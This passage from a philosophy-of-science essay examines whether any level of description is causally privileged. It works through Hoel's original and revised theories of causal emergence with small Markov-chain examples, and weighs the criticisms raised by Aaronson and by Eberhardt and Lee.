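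This is good evidence against explanatory privilege, which Potochnik takes reductionism to require. It fits Danks's view well, because what a researcher wants to know affects which explanation is best. But it is weaker evidence against metaphysical privilege. Potochnik criticises the assumption that the causes of a thing's behaviour must be inside it or close to it. Someone can believe in a finest level without assuming this, since a complete fine-grained model would include the ibis's mates and surroundings as well as its molecules.

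Franklin agrees with Potochnik that scientific explanations do not divide neatly into levels. A model of a steel rail covers such a wide range of scales that it has no obvious place in a hierarchy, so Franklin suggests that any levels are relative to a particular problem. But Franklin thinks that even without a hierarchy, smaller-scale facts typically explain why larger-scale models work, while Potochnik expects no such general relation between explanations.

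### Can a coarse level carry more information?

Hoel and colleagues proposed in 2013 that a coarse level can have stronger causal relations than the finer level that determines it, which they called causal emergence. The theory uses effective information, a measure that Hoel (2016) developed further in *When the map is better than the territory*. This is the measure of causal information that Kinney and Lombrozo discussed, except that the investigator must set the system to each of its n states equally often. The cause is the state the investigator sets, and the effect is the state that follows.

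Consider a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to each of those three states with probability 1/3. If it is in state 4, it stays there.

If someone sets each state a quarter of the time, each state also follows a quarter of the time. The uncertainty about the next state is then 2 bits. Learning that the system was set to state 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely results, or log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. Learning that it was set to state 4 leaves none. The effective information is therefore

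2 − ¾ · 1.585 ≈ 0.81 bits

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, A, gives a coarse system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. If someone sets A and state 4 equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and learning which state was set removes all of it, so the effective information has risen to 1 bit.

Hoel explains the increase by splitting effective information into three parts:

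EI = (determinism − degeneracy) · log<sub>2</sub> n

Determinism measures how certain the next state is, given the present one. Degeneracy measures how much different states lead to the same results. The last term depends only on the number of states. The four-state model scores (0.41 − 0) · 2 ≈ 0.81, and the merged model scores (1 − 0) · 1 = 1. The merged model scores higher because merging more than doubles the determinism and only halves the last term.

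Merging states can also lower effective information. Suppose a machine repeatedly cycles through four states in a fixed order. Its effective information is 2 bits, the most that four states allow. If someone records only whether the machine is in the first two states or the last two, it seems to switch between these pairs at random half the time, and the effective information is zero. List uses such cases to argue that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another.

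The original theory picked out the level with the most effective information. That level would have a strong form of explanatory privilege, since it would depend on the system's causal structure and not on what anyone wanted to know. The theory would also explain why we say that a room's temperature caused a thermostat to read 20°C. The exact arrangement of the particles was not necessary, because many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

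### Where the extra information comes from

The coarse model's advantage depends on how often the investigator sets each state. In the four-state system, equal weights mean setting the system to one of states 1, 2 and 3 three quarters of the time. In the merged system, equal weights mean setting it to A only half the time. If the investigator keeps the original weights of ¾ for A and ¼ for state 4, the merged system carries

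¾ · log<sub>2</sub> (4/3) + ¼ · log<sub>2</sub> 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

which is exactly what the fine model carries. The table adds an intermediate model that merges only states 1 and 2.

| Model | Information with equal weights for its own states | Information with the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| States 1 and 2 merged | 0.92 bits | 0.81 bits |
| States 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1.00 bit | 0.81 bits |

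The fine model can also match the coarse model's higher score. If the investigator sets states 1, 2 and 3 each a sixth of the time and state 4 half the time, the four-state model carries 1 bit. In general, if both models use matching weights, merging states can preserve or reduce the information but cannot increase it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017). He holds that the weights of the coarse states should come from adding up the weights of the fine ones. He adds that even an orthodox reductionist can accept that higher levels are useful.

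Hoel replied in *A Primer on Causal Emergence* by comparing the equal weights to an A/B test, where a company shows two versions of a web page to similar numbers of people. The company wants to know what difference the version makes, so it doesn't matter how common each version was before the test. Hoel later added that if the coarse weights had to match the fine ones, we would have to weight a light switch's positions by numbers of atoms to measure how the switch affects a bulb.

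This defence of equal weights is fair for someone testing a particular switch or web page. But the equal weights are then part of the experiment, and the experimenter has already decided which states to distinguish. The fine model's score depends on a similar decision. If we describe state 4 as two states that the system moves between at random, the effective information rises from 0.81 to 0.97 bits, although the new distinction makes no difference to what the system does next. A comparison meant to show that the system itself has a privileged level should not depend on such a choice.

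### Averaging over different effects

Eberhardt and Lee (2022) also argue in *Causal Emergence* that Hoel's original method can merge states that have different effects, because it defines an intervention on a coarse state as an average of interventions on the fine states it contains. The coarse intervention is then ambiguous in the same way as changing total cholesterol.

Suppose, for example, that state 3 of the four-state system now leads to states 1 and 2 with a probability of 40% each and to state 4 with a probability of 20%, while everything else stays the same. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into A still raises the effective information, from about 0.80 to 0.82 bits. But someone who sets the system to A may have set it to state 1, which never leads directly to state 4, or to state 3, which does so 20% of the time. The coarse model replaces these probabilities with the average over the three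 states, 6.7%.

Eberhardt and Lee also object that the result can depend on the order in which one simplifies. In the altered system, the coarse model implies that the chance of going from A to state 4 within two steps is

1 − (14/15)² ≈ 12.9%

If we instead follow the fine states for two steps before merging them, the chance is 11.1%. The results differ because state 3 never leads back to itself, so after one step the system is less likely to be in state 3 than the coarse model assumes. A researcher who merges states and then skips every second measurement will therefore get a different model from one who does so in the opposite order.

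Eberhardt and Lee trace both problems to the averaging and to the equal weights, which they describe as "extraneous to the system under investigation". One of the paper's reviewers agreed that the gain depends on using mismatched weights at the two levels, but saw nothing wrong with this if the aim is to study how a mechanism responds to inputs rather than what a system actually does over time.

That distinction is helpful, but it limits what Hoel's original theory can show. A mechanism may respond most reliably to a coarse set of inputs, so an engineer has good reason to use those inputs, but this doesn't show that the coarse level contains causal information missing from the fine one.

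### Hoel's revised theory

In *Now published*, which announced a new version of the theory, Hoel wrote that "holes and flaws existed" in the original mathematics and that only Hoel could see some of them. The new version keeps the basic idea that coarse levels correct errors. A message can survive a noisy telephone line if many slightly different signals count as the same message, and Hoel thinks coarse states reduce uncertainty about causes in a similar way.

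*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) drops the term for the number of states and keeps determinism minus degeneracy, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The method no longer selects a single level. It starts with the finest model, merges states one step at a time, and records how much each step raises the score.

In the original four-state system, the finest model scores 0.41. The score rises by 0.17 when states 1 and 2 merge and by another 0.42 when state 3 joins them. Hoel treats these three numbers as the causal contributions of the three levels. On this view, the coarse levels add to the finest level rather than replace it, and any single level shows only part of the system's causal structure.

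Hoel also measures how evenly the gains are spread across levels and calls this emergent complexity. In one eight-state system, most of the gain came from the last and coarsest step, and the emergent complexity was 1.67 bits. A similar system with more structure at intermediate levels had 2.07 bits. In *I Figured Out How to Engineer Emergence*, Hoel describes a later paper, "Engineering Emergence", on systems with various distributions of causation, including top-heavy and bottom-heavy ones.

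The new theory answers much of Eberhardt and Lee's criticism because Hoel discards any coarse model that predicts different movements from the fine one. He compares their predictions from every starting state over the next five steps, which would rule out merging states 1, 2 and 3 in the altered system. When the predictions match from every starting state, it doesn't matter which fine state an investigator sets, or whether they merge states before or after skipping steps.

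Hoel also claims that the gains no longer depend on equal weights. This is true of the four-state system, where the original weights give scores of 0.41, 0.51 and 0.81. But all three models carry the same 0.81 bits of information. The score rises because it is this information divided by the maximum for the model's number of states, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two.

Hoel illustrates the new theory's advantages with a system whose eight states form two blocks of four. The system moves at random within whichever block it is in. The fine model and the two-state coarse model both carry 1 bit of information, so the original theory finds no emergence. The new score rises from 1/3 to 1 even though the information stays the same, because 1 bit is a third of what eight states could carry but all that two states could carry.

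Hoel also has a version of the score based on sufficiency (how likely the effect is given the cause) and necessity (how unlikely the effect is without it). For the four-state system, this score rises from 0.33 in the fine model to 1 in the coarse one, with either set of weights. It rises partly because the coarse effect is easier to predict. State 1 leads to state 2 only a third of the time, whereas A always leads to A. But the fine model also implies that a system in state 1 will certainly move to state 1, 2 or 3, the states that make up A.

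The rest of the rise reflects a real difference. State 1 is sufficient for remaining in A but not necessary, because states 2 and 3 would have had the same result. Yablo makes the same point about the pigeon, which would have pecked at crimson as well as scarlet. Hoel's revised theory can therefore be seen as measuring proportionality across a whole system. Like proportionality, it gives a reason to prefer coarse explanations of coarse effects, but it does not show that the fine model leaves out any causal fact.

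Hoel's method also has practical limits. It requires choosing one sequence of mergers, and Hoel has yet to combine all the possible sequences. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and 20 states in about 52 trillion, so large systems require shortcuts.

### What would refute the claim that no level is privileged?

Refuting Danks by appealing to the finest level requires first showing that there is one and that it contains causes, which some philosophers of physics doubt. Explaining dislocations in terms of atoms is not enough, because atoms also have parts.

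They would then have to show that the finest description is best for every goal. If detail took no effort to obtain or use, an ideal decision-maker would never expect to do worse by having more of it. But Danks is concerned with people who have to choose a theory without direct access to the facts, and Franklin agrees that an engineer who models a rail atom by atom will often go wrong. A believer in the finest level could reply that these difficulties don't affect which description is best. The disagreement would then be about the meaning of "best", and Danks could accept that one level determines all the others without giving up goal-dependence.

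Hoel's original argument would have to show that the system itself determines the weights, and that the level with the highest score is best whatever one wants to know. The four-state system is a counterexample to the second claim. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the system enters state 2. If the system is now in state 1, the fine model gives a one in three chance that the alarm will sound next. The merged model has the higher score, but it cannot give this probability because it does not distinguish state 2 from states 1 and 3.

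The revised theory no longer claims that a single level is privileged, although someone could still use its scores to pick one. It would challenge Danks in a different way if it showed that each level's contribution does not depend on anyone's goals. To show this, Hoel would need to justify dividing by the number of bits a model could carry and explain why the answer should not depend on which states someone chose to distinguish at the start.

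Even a successful version might favour the finest level. Hoel accepts that there is no causal emergence if every fine state leads with certainty to a next state that no other fine state leads to, as in the machine that goes through four states in order. If the fundamental laws work like this, the finest model of the universe already has the highest possible score. Hoel replies that such a model would have to cover the whole universe, leaving nobody outside it to intervene, and so no causation. This reply protects coarse causes only by denying that the finest level has any causes.
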